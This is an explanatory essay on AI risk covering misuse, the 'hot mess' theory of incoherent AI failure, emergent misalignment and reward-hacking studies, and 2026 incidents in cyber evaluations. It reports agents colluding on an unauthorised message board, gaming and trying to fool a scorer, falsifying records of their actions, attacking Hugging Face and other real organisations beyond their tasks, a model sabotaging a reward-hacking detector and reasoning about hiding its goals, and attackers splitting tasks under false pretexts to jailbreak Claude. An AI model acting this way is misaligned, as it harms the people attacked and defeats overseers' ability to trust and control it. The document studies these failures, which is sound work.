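Persuasion is harder to classify as misuse, because trying to change someone's mind is legal and usually harmless. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) reported that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

The donations make this evidence more convincing than a survey in which people only say they have changed their minds. However, people in an experiment have agreed to pay attention, whereas a propagandist must first find an audience willing to listen. An advantage in conversation also doesn't show that AI could swing an election, since voters hear from many sides and talk to each other.

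The result matters for misuse because the same conversation could raise money for famine relief or for a fake charity. The only difference may be who owns the bank account, which the model cannot check.

### Why developers cannot guarantee refusals

Amodei's argument from opacity also applies to misuse, because developers who cannot find every jailbreak cannot guarantee that a model will refuse harmful requests. Anthropic therefore also uses classifiers, separate programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons. For some models, the classifiers account for nearly 5% of the total running cost, and Amodei fears that competitors may leave them out to save money.

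The value of understanding models better depends on why a model complies with a harmful request. Sometimes the request is plainly dangerous, but unusual wording gets round the model's training. Researchers who understood the fault might be able to repair it, so Amodei's argument is good in these cases. In other cases the request seems innocent. The attackers in the espionage campaign told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing defences, and divided the attack into small tasks that looked legitimate on their own. Even a complete view of Claude's internals might have revealed only a model doing what appeared to be honest security work.

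The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think developers are unlikely to prevent misuse by changing the model itself. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that whether a task is harmful often depends on context the model lacks. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the user will send it to customers or use it for phishing, which means tricking people into handing over passwords. Refusing all such requests would make the model useless for marketing, but accepting them would help criminals. Giving the model enough personal information to judge each user's intentions would create new privacy and security risks.

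A single small task can look harmless, but a company that runs a model on its own servers sees many requests and can recognise a pattern across them. Anthropic eventually noticed the espionage campaign because it went on for so long. The company then banned the accounts, but too late to prevent every intrusion.

Opacity therefore explains part of the danger from outside users, but very little of the danger from a government or company that owns a model, because the owner can train it to comply.

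### How long access limits can help

Monitoring and bans work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model. Users can undo its training to refuse harmful requests, and the developer cannot take back the copies. The value of keeping a dangerous closed model under control therefore depends partly on how soon an open model has the same capabilities.

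AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. On the 32-step cyber range, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. These results, with those for another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have equally good open ones.

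If the lag stayed the same, an open model as capable as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would appear between August and November. But AISI warned that its results could not predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump in capability. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models. The scores come from a joint British and American study, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The gap does not convert neatly into months, but its size suggests that open models were still some way behind.

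Developers of open models can also try to leave out dangerous abilities. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the training of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, while a similar version without the precautions scored 90.5%. Nobody has independently verified these figures. Even if they are correct, the precautions only slowed the increase in hacking ability, since the model was still better at hacking than its predecessor.

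AISI measured only cyber skills, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. In cybersecurity, limits on access seem to give organisations extra months rather than years, and the benefit depends on whether they use that time to improve their defences.

### Defences outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort to prevent misuse into defences outside the AI model. Against phishing, they recommend email filters, safer browsers and staff training, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Against biological weapons, they recommend checks on people who try to buy the materials. They don't oppose training models to refuse, which can discourage casual misuse. But they reject policies that restrict powerful AI to a few organisations, because defenders would lose access to it while determined attackers trained their own.

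AI can help defenders. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks using leading models to look for weaknesses in its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

The usual reply is that attack may improve faster than defence. An attacker needs only one way in, so the defender has to close them all. As an invented example, suppose a program has 50 flaws and its owner finds and fixes 45. If an attacker has a 20% chance of finding each remaining flaw, the chance of finding at least one is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). Now suppose better AI helps both sides. The owner fixes 49 flaws, and the attacker has a 60% chance of finding the last one. The program has a fifth as many unfixed flaws as before, yet the attacker's chance of finding one has fallen only from 67% to 60%. An owner who fixed nothing would almost certainly suffer a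 break-in.

Money matters too. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that models got further into simulated networks the more computing power they could use, with no sign of levelling off. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) discusses the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders must spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. A large bank may be able to afford this, but a small hospital probably can't. However, one repair to widely used software can protect everyone who installs it, an advantage for defenders that this comparison leaves out.

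Narayanan and Kapoor's own account of technology also raises a difficulty for their proposal. They argue that the effects of AI will be gradual because organisations take a long time to change how they work. If so, many organisations will also be slow to adopt better defences. Criminals have fewer rules and committees to slow them down, and Anthropic reports that the method it described in November 2025 had spread widely among attackers within ten months. It also describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents reworked its malware whenever security products detected it.

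Amodei thinks defenders have a better chance in cybersecurity than in biology, because a disease spreads by itself, whereas people have to detect it and organise the vaccination of a whole population. He supports screening orders for synthetic genes, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, but cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu virus. The study is a good reason to strengthen screening, but it also suggests that people should not count on defences outside the model until they are in place.

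### Marginal risk

Other critics ask how much AI adds to what criminals can already do. The marginal risk of an AI system is the harm that people can do with it minus the harm they could do with existing tools. In the earlier invented example, where a more capable system raised criminals' yearly damage from $100 million to $300 million, the marginal risk was $200 million a year.

This is a fair demand, since it would be silly to restrict a model for repeating what is in any library. But it can mislead people who look only at the tools. The attackers in the espionage campaign relied mostly on ordinary security software that anyone can download, but Claude did most of the skilled work, which used to take people many hours. When attacks take less human labour, attackers can make more attempts, even if each one is no more likely to succeed.

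Critics of the alarm over Mythos Preview point out, as Epoch AI notes, that GPT-5.5 performed about as well on a range of cyber tests and that its release did not lead to a catastrophe. This is a good reason not to treat a high test score as a forecast of disaster. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if an equally capable model had open weights, because OpenAI can monitor how people use GPT-5.5. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue that governments should consider simulations and adversarial tests as well as harm that has already happened.

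A new model's marginal risk also depends on what it is compared with. If a dangerous open-weight model is already available, a new one that is only slightly more dangerous adds little risk, and its developer can truthfully say so. But if ten successive models each raise attackers' success rate by 15% over the one before, the success rate roughly quadruples, even though every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little risk.

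## Whether capable systems fail at random or in a consistent direction

A person who misuses an AI system gives it an aim, and all the harm serves that aim. When nobody intends harm, the system's failures might be random, like the faults behind most industrial accidents, or they might keep leading to the same unwanted result, as they would if the system were pursuing a wrong aim.

Failures add up to more when they share a direction than when they are random. Suppose the AI agents handling a company's payments make 10,000 errors of 1,000 dollars each in a year. If each error is as likely to gain the company money as to lose it, most of them cancel out, and the net effect is typically about 100,000 dollars (1,000 × √10,000). If every error sends money to the same outside account, the loss is 10 million dollars, and whoever controls that account can spend it. Random errors don't advance any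 goal in this way, but they still do harm, because every customer whose payment went astray has to get it back.

People who worry about opacity or unreliability mostly expect scattered failures, while those who fear loss of control expect consistent ones, because an agent cannot gain power if it errs in a different direction each time. Amodei's middle position also requires at least some of a model's odd behaviours to persist. Evidence about how failures change as systems improve should therefore affect which of these views people hold.

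### The hot mess theory

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed in an essay that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, meaning that their actions serve a single set of goals less consistently. He called this the "hot mess theory". Fears about misaligned superintelligence usually assume the opposite, that a very intelligent system would pursue one consistent set of goals in everything it did. As evidence for his theory, he pointed out that people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on Earth, change their goals and sabotage their own plans. Similarly, when the language models of the time misbehaved, they were almost never pursuing a clear goal of their own, and a small change in the wording of a request could make them do something else.

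To test the idea, he recruited 14 scientists he knew, with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Some of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations, 60 entries in all. Five raters ranked the whole list by intelligence and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

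Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment, and it measured only what a few people with similar training believed. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the question differently. Intelligent behaviour can also look incoherent to someone who doesn't follow the reasons for it. He suggested that crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, and that people understand less of what crows do.

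Even if the theory is right, an incoherent system could be dangerous. A commenter in the forum discussion *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* pointed out that the argument seems to need the premise that an agent can harm a weaker one only if it also plans more coherently. That premise is false, since elephants have much more to fear from people than from ants, however incoherent people are. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* proposes asking instead how much influence a system has on its surroundings.

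Sohl-Dickstein had partly anticipated this when he wrote that an agent's effective ability is roughly its total ability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. If total ability grows tenfold while that share falls by half, the agent still becomes five times as effective.

Even so, he found the theory somewhat reassuring. A coherent, misaligned system might cooperate until its aims conflicted with people's, whereas developers would notice an incoherent one at every stage. He added that if intelligence and coherence ever began to rise together, people should treat it as a warning.

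### Separating bias from variance

Sohl-Dickstein later joined Anthropic and helped to replace the survey with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, divided the errors of AI models into a part that repeats and a part that changes from run to run:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Suppose a room is 20 degrees. One thermometer always reads 22, so its bias is 2, its variance is 0 and its average squared error is 4. Another reads 18 half the time and 22 the other half. Its average reading is 20, so its bias is 0, but its variance and average squared error are both 4. The two are equally inaccurate, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction.

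Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

The figure is 0 for the first thermometer and 1 for the second. A model scores 0 if it makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes have no common direction. The score does not depend on how often the model is wrong.

The researchers did most of this work in the summer of 2025, and newer models have since overtaken the ones they used. They mainly used Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family, which comes in several sizes. All of these models can reason in writing before they answer.

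The five kinds of task included GPQA, which has graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and MMLU, which has easier multiple-choice questions on many subjects. In SWE-bench, an agent repairs faults in real software, and small automatic checks called unit tests show whether the repair worked. Models also answered safety questions about matters such as being switched off or accepting changes to their goals. On one question about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt, although the researchers chose this example because it was among the most variable.

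For the fifth task, they trained their own small models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a simple optimiser, a program that improves a result step by step, like someone walking downhill to the lowest point of a valley. Each model received its current position, predicted the next step, and continued from wherever that step led. This let them watch a model learn to pursue a goal they had defined exactly.

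To separate bias from variance on the other tasks, the researchers had the same model attempt each question at least 30 times. On GPQA and MMLU, for instance, they put ten different sets of worked examples before a question and took three answers with each set. Their estimates averaged over all the questions had settled by about 30 samples, though the estimates for individual questions may not have.

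### How error-incoherence changes with length and size

The most consistent finding, across every kind of task, was that variance accounted for a larger share of models' error the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took.

Model size had a less regular effect. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they used, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Longer reasoning went with lower accuracy, so it served as a rough measure of difficulty. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors in every group. Their errors also became less incoherent on the easy questions, but somewhat more incoherent on the hardest ones, because bias fell faster than variance there. The pattern was noisy and varied between model families. Llama 3, for example, did not show this increase in incoherence on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence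 better than model size did.

In the valley task, every model's error-incoherence rose as it took more steps, and larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance. The researchers conclude that these models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. But they turned off the randomness in the models' output for this task, so the variance came from different starting points rather than from repeated attempts at the same problem. This inconsistency is therefore slightly different from the kind in the other experiments.

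A developer can also set how long a model is allowed to reason. Raising this budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. This reduction was much smaller than the increase in error-incoherence when a model happened to reason for longer than usual about a question.

Averaging several answers worked much better. If a model's answers vary independently, the average of E answers has the same bias as a single answer but only 1/E of the variance. The researchers confirmed this with o4-mini on GPQA, averaging up to 32 answers. Suppose a model has a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, so its error is 0.20 and its error-incoherence is 80%. Averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.04, the error to 0.08 and the error-incoherence to 50%. With 16 answers, the variance is 0.01 and the error is 0.05. More averaging cannot bring the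 error below 0.04, because every answer shares the same bias.

Averaging 16 attempts is an easy remedy for a model that answers questions, but an agent often can't use it, because actions such as deleting a customer's files can't be repeated and averaged.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a system pursuing a goal it wasn't trained to pursue. They imagine an AI system that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and causes a meltdown. If they are right, people who fear unreliable systems are worried about the likelier danger.

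### Why better models can look more random

How much we can learn from comparing weaker and stronger models depends on what error-incoherence measures. Suppose two models each answer two questions many times. One is always right on the first question and always wrong on the second. The other is right half the time on each question. Both models have an error rate of 50%.

If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, the first model's variance is 0 because its answers never vary, so its error-incoherence is also 0. The second model's average score on each question is 0.5. Its squared bias is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and its variance is also 0.25, so its error-incoherence is 0.5. A model that does no better than a coin toss on every question therefore counts as only half incoherent, because its average score is still 0.5 below that of a right answer.

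The same calculation works for any task that a model either passes or fails. If it passes with probability p, then

Error = 1 − p

Bias² = (1 − p)²

Variance = p(1 − p)

The last two add up to (1 − p)(1 − p + p), which is 1 − p, as they should. Dividing the variance by the error gives

Error-incoherence = p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p

On a single pass-or-fail test, error-incoherence equals the success rate, so a model that passes 90% of the time has an error-incoherence of 0.9. If a model improves on such a test, its remaining failures count as more random, whatever their cause.

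With many tests, the overall figure is an average of the success rates, weighted by how often the model fails each test, so it can fall even when the model improves. Suppose a model passes one test 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, which gives an overall figure of 28%. If a new version always passes the first test and does no better on the second, the figure falls to 20%, because all the remaining failures are on the second test. But if a model passes all the tests about equally often, the figure is close to its success rate and automatically rises as that rate improves.

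This derivation applies to the researchers' measure for SWE-bench, which uses unit tests. It does not readily explain their finding about length there. A lower success rate on any single test lowers error-incoherence, but longer attempts generally had both more errors and higher error-incoherence.

For the multiple-choice questions, the main measure of error is instead the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The models gave a probability for each option, and the error on a question is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Bias is the divergence between the right answer and the model's average prediction, and variance is the average divergence between that average prediction and the individual ones. The average prediction is a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities together instead of adding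 them.

Suppose a question has two options, and a model assigns the right one a probability of 90% in half its runs and 10% in the other half. Its average prediction is 50%, which makes the bias 0.69. The variance is 0.51, so its error-incoherence is 42%. A model that assigns the right option 50% every time has the same bias but no variance, so its error-incoherence is 0. Error-incoherence therefore depends on the probabilities a model assigns as well as on how often it is right, and the rule that it equals the success rate no longer holds.

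Both measures depend on correct answer keys. If a key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time counts as consistently mistaken.

### Criticisms of the paper

The main criticism in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (RobertM, 2026) is that readers would take the word "incoherence" in its ordinary sense, in which an incoherent agent is muddled and cannot carry out a plan. The original version of the "Hot Mess" paper used the word for the share of error due to variance. By that definition, a highly capable agent that made very few mistakes, none of them alike, would be almost wholly incoherent, while a broken program that always gave the same answer would be perfectly coherent.

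His example is a model with a variance of one in a thousand and a bias of one in a million. At least 99.9% of its error comes from variance, but he doesn't think this should reassure us that the model won't consistently pursue goals that conflict with people's. This is a good objection, because the measure covers each part's share of the error but leaves out how much harm that part could do. If an agent makes 1,000 harmless slips and once hands control of a bank to a criminal, the slips make up 99.9% of its failures but cause hardly any of the damage.

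RobertM also accuses the paper of selective reporting. Its abstract correctly states that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but in most of the experiments that compared model sizes, larger models had lower or about the same error-incoherence. With Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, error-incoherence fell with size in four of five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM first wrote that coherence increased with size in "almost every" experiment, but softened this claim after another reader objected.

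One of the researchers replied in the discussion beneath the critique that two of their three settings showed a robust link between intelligence and error-incoherence, and that the third gave a mixed result. But those two were Sohl-Dickstein's survey and the valley task, which used models thousands of times smaller than ordinary language models. Only the third setting measured real language models. The researchers summarised the results more fairly elsewhere, when they said that size and error-incoherence have an inconsistent relationship.

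The finding about length is stronger, but the difficulty of the questions might explain it without any theory of intelligence. Models reason for longer about harder questions and also make more slips of every kind on them. Unless deliberate misbehaviour increased just as fast, variance would account for a larger share of the error.

The researchers tried to rule this out by splitting each question's samples into those with more reasoning than the median and those with less. Accuracy differed only slightly between the halves, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning. This is a partial answer, because short reasoning may lead to only one or two of the options on a given question, while a longer chain of plausible steps can end at any of the four. In that case the extra variety comes from the question and would appear whoever was answering it.

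Measuring variance may also lump together failures that need different remedies. An agent might delete a customer database during a long clean-up job for different reasons. It may have been told to leave the database alone but lost track of that instruction 200 steps later. It may never have been told, and not have opened the one file that would have warned it. Or it may have had the warning in view, weighed it against finishing on time and chosen badly. Only the last is a failure of values in the sense that worries alignment researchers. To tell these cases apart, a developer could repeat the warning just before the deletion, then give the agent an easy way to ask for more information. If it still deletes the database after both changes, its priorities are probably at fault.

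Some variation is a sign of skill. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, since an opponent can exploit any pattern. A commenter on the critique made this point about games in general and worried that the measure would treat skilful randomness as noise. That would happen only where the researchers had marked one particular move as correct, but being hard to predict also helps in many dangerous activities, such as evading a search.

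### The researchers' reply and their own caveat

The researchers accepted part of the criticism. One wrote that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise, and that some of the writing overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. They then revised the paper and the blog post that summarised it. The conference abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* still describes models as becoming more incoherent as they reason for longer, while the revised abstract describes only their failures that way. The revised blog post drops a closing point about the dangers of unpredictability and instead explains that the method needs tasks with clear right answers, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals.

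They stood by the central claim. In a further reply, one of them argued that RobertM's nearly perfect model would be much preferable to one with consistent errors, because any unwanted goal it pursued would differ between copies and over time. The same researcher said the paper does account for deceptive systems, because such a system would repeatedly bring about a result nobody wanted, which would show up as bias. The researcher added that measurements on small models have often predicted the behaviour of much larger ones and are a better guide to superintelligence than thought experiments.

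David Johnston, another participant in the discussion, gave a clearer reason to think the measurements are relevant. Yudkowsky and people who agree with him expect training to produce systems whose abilities carry over to new situations better than their intended goals do. Such a system would be able to achieve its goals even when they were bad, so its failures should be consistent. If a very capable model's failures were mostly random, that would count against the theory, though Johnston considered the current evidence extremely weak.

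RobertM answers that a deceptive system would behave well while researchers were measuring it, so its only visible errors would be honest mistakes, which vary. This is a serious problem for reassurance based on tests, and models' ability to recognise tests makes it worse. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the measurements altogether, because if a theory predicts random-looking errors from both honest and deceptive systems, those errors don't support the theory either.

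The researchers' main caveat concerns rewards. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was negligible in their experiments, where the right answers were clear, but it may not be in real training. As models improve, variance and the first gap should both shrink, but getting better at earning a badly chosen reward does not close the second gap.

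Suppose, with invented figures, that a flawed reward contributes a constant 0.01 to a model's error and variance contributes the other 0.16. Error-incoherence is then 94%. If better training cuts the variance to 0.001, error-incoherence falls to 9%. The model now makes far fewer errors, but nearly all the remaining ones are in the same direction. The researchers therefore conclude that reward hacking deserves relatively more attention, which puts them closer to people who fear loss of control than the phrase "industrial accidents" suggests.

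### Evidence of consistent failure

Errors from flawed training can spread to unrelated tasks. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user, then asked it questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity or giving advice that could get the user hurt. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the retrained model's rate was about 6%.

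In a comparison group, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, and the same code did not have this effect. The model therefore seems to have learned something from the apparent intention behind the code. In June 2025, Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues found a similar internal pattern in models that had become misaligned through different kinds of bad advice. Removing the pattern found in one model from other models largely stopped their misbehaviour, which is evidence that the models were failing in a consistent direction.

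In January 2026, *Nature* published a version of Betley and colleagues' work that reports the effect in several models, with misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases.

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more realistic case than training on sabotaged code, which nobody would deliberately do to a commercial model. They gave a model documents that described ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a test program early so that it reported success. Then they trained it on tasks from Anthropic's own training where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, and at about the same point it also did worse on tests of misbehaviour that nobody had trained into it.

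When the researchers asked the model to help write a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked what its goals were, it reasoned about hiding its real goals in about half of cases. Ordinary safety training with chat-style requests made it behave well in conversation, but it continued to misbehave on agentic tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable, the remedy Amodei describes, reduced the spread of misbehaviour by 75% to 90%, even though the cheating continued.

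Gurnee and colleagues' Jacobian lens showed "fraud" inside a model that had learned to cheat, even while the model was writing a routine program. A fault that is active on ordinary tasks looks more like a lasting disposition than a one-off mistake.

These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that failures have no direction. The code, the conversation and the sabotage have little in common except that a malicious assistant might produce all of them. But Betley and colleagues stressed that their models were inconsistent and often acted normally, and most of the evidence comes from short answers rather than plans carried out over days. Like the blackmail and cheating results, this pattern fits Amodei's account better than the classic argument.

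The bias–variance measure would miss much of this. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of giving a malicious answer to each question. Its success rate is 80%, so on a pass-or-fail measure its error-incoherence is also 80%. Likewise, a 12% chance of sabotage on each task gives an error-incoherence of 88%. Most of the error would count as random, even though every failure served the same end. The form of the misbehaviour may be quite predictable even when nobody can predict its timing, which is all the measure shows.

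An occasional malicious answer from a chatbot may be manageable, since a developer can compare several answers and discard the odd one out. But if an agent acting alone has an independent 12% chance of sabotaging each task, it has a 92% chance of sabotaging at least one of 20 tasks (1 − 0.88²⁰).

### What experiment would settle the matter

A better experiment would record whether the model failed and what each failure led to. Researchers could give agents long tasks on a sealed-off network. In a failed run, an agent might gain more access, disable the monitoring, earn a high score without doing the work, or just break something or achieve nothing.

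If there were five such outcomes and careless errors were equally likely to lead to each, about 20 in every 100 failures should leave the agent with more access. If 60 did, chance would be a very poor explanation. Some mistakes are easier to make than others, though, so the researchers would need to vary the setup. They might put the command that grants access where a careless agent would often run it in half the runs, and somewhere out of the way in the rest. Moving the command out of the way would make a careless agent run it less often, but an agent seeking access would still find it. The researchers could also block that route and see what the agent does next. If it finds another way to the same result, it has an aim in the thin sense that matters here. If it gives up or fails differently, it probably doesn't.

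The researchers would have to repeat this with several generations of models and adjust the tasks so that each generation succeeded about equally often. Otherwise, differences in success rate or difficulty could be mistaken for differences in consistency, as they can in the existing work. They should also train some copies on sound rewards and others on flawed ones. The hot mess theory predicts that the failures of soundly trained models will stay scattered as the models improve and the tasks get longer. The classic argument for loss of control predicts that failures will increasingly leave the model with more access, more resources or less oversight, even when the rewards look sound. If only the models trained on flawed rewards failed in this way, Hägele and colleagues would be right about where to direct research, and developers would have a specific fault to fix.

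A model that recognised the test could still spoil the result by behaving well throughout. Researchers could check its internals for signs of recognition, but current methods miss some of these signs. They could also examine failures in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. However, they could not vary the details or repeat the same task a hundred times in that setting.

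## What the incidents of 2026 show

Several times in 2026, AI agents attacked real organisations while developers or outside testers were measuring the agents' skills. These incidents were less controlled than an experiment, but they reveal more than most accidents because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and investigators could read it afterwards. In some cases, investigators also restarted a model from the middle of an incident to see whether it would do the same again.

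### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Under the instructions, an agent would fail if it got the flag any other way. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each one to work alone, without internet access.

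For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI studying the records of about 1,300 agents. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised message board and used it to share more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Around 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

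The message board began with a request for help from an agent that had concluded its task was impossible. The agent may well have been right, since ExploitGym's developers estimate that nobody can exploit 30% to 40% of the target programs through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the tasks. These make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so being stuck was clearly a major reason agents used it.

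No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They found working login details for it on the public internet and then used previously unknown security flaws to get into its servers. On 11 July hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part. They obtained some private data and many more passwords before Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July.

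Over the next six days, agents broke into OpenAI's own research network and gained full control of part of it. OpenAI noticed on 19 July. Hugging Face had announced the attack three days earlier, without knowing who was responsible.

### Why the agents attacked

Early accounts described the attack as a search for answers. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking through Hugging Face's data for solutions that would let them pass the test, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But METR concluded a month later that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked.

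Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But some had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they had found the flag. They spent the next days looking for ways to make a cheated answer look honest, and hoped that other ExploitGym records stored at Hugging Face would contain clues about the scorer.

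OpenAI's scorer did not make that check. Before the attack began, the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. One wrote that it should not harm real systems without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the hesitant agent carried on as if someone in charge had given permission. Others refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical", and a few tried to stop private data from leaving Hugging Face.

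OpenAI thinks training encouraged this behaviour. During one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and scoring code, and the training rewarded them for it. Unauthorised communication also became more common during the run. OpenAI had trained some agents to work in teams, and it believes others carried the habit over to tasks they were supposed to do alone.

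At least 20% of the agents METR studied showed a clear interest in falsifying records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than a person. This is only partly reassuring, because a false record would mislead a human investigator just as well.

METR's account has some weaknesses. Its three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of it. METR could not rule out that a model involved in the attack had misled them about what happened. OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse. The Decoder reports that METR wants full investigations to answer both questions. For now, the explanation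 that training produced the behaviour rests on OpenAI's own analysis.

### Claude models in misconfigured tests

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. In each case Anthropic had told the model to attack a fictional target in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the model connected to the internet.

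Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company's systems were real but continued the attack. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application, worked out that the company was real, and stopped.

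Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models appeared to believe that everything was simulated. In September it withdrew that description, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Its researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of doing harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's restraint may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most replays.

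By then Anthropic had found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It widened its search to 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out that this investigation is separate from METR's November report on how Anthropic uses AI in its research.

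### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a similar discovery on 28 July. The institute had run seven models on simulated networks, 122 times in all. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. The other five models took none in 44 runs. If they had taken unsanctioned actions in the same proportion of runs as Mythos 5, AISI would have expected to see such actions in about nine of the 44.

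In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had to break out of anything.

According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, the agent wrote that GitHub, the website hosting the project, was probably "genuinely real", but apparently decided that the developers there were part of the exercise. AISI and Anthropic published further studies in October. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the record, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. It often continued after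 AISI told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Did the developer or tester expect it? | Was it scattered or directed? | Could a much weaker model have done it? | Did anyone intend the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | No, although some staff had seen early signs | Directed at passing a test, with some quarrels between agents | Very unlikely | No |
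| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | No | Directed in all four runs | Possibly, as the techniques were basic | No |
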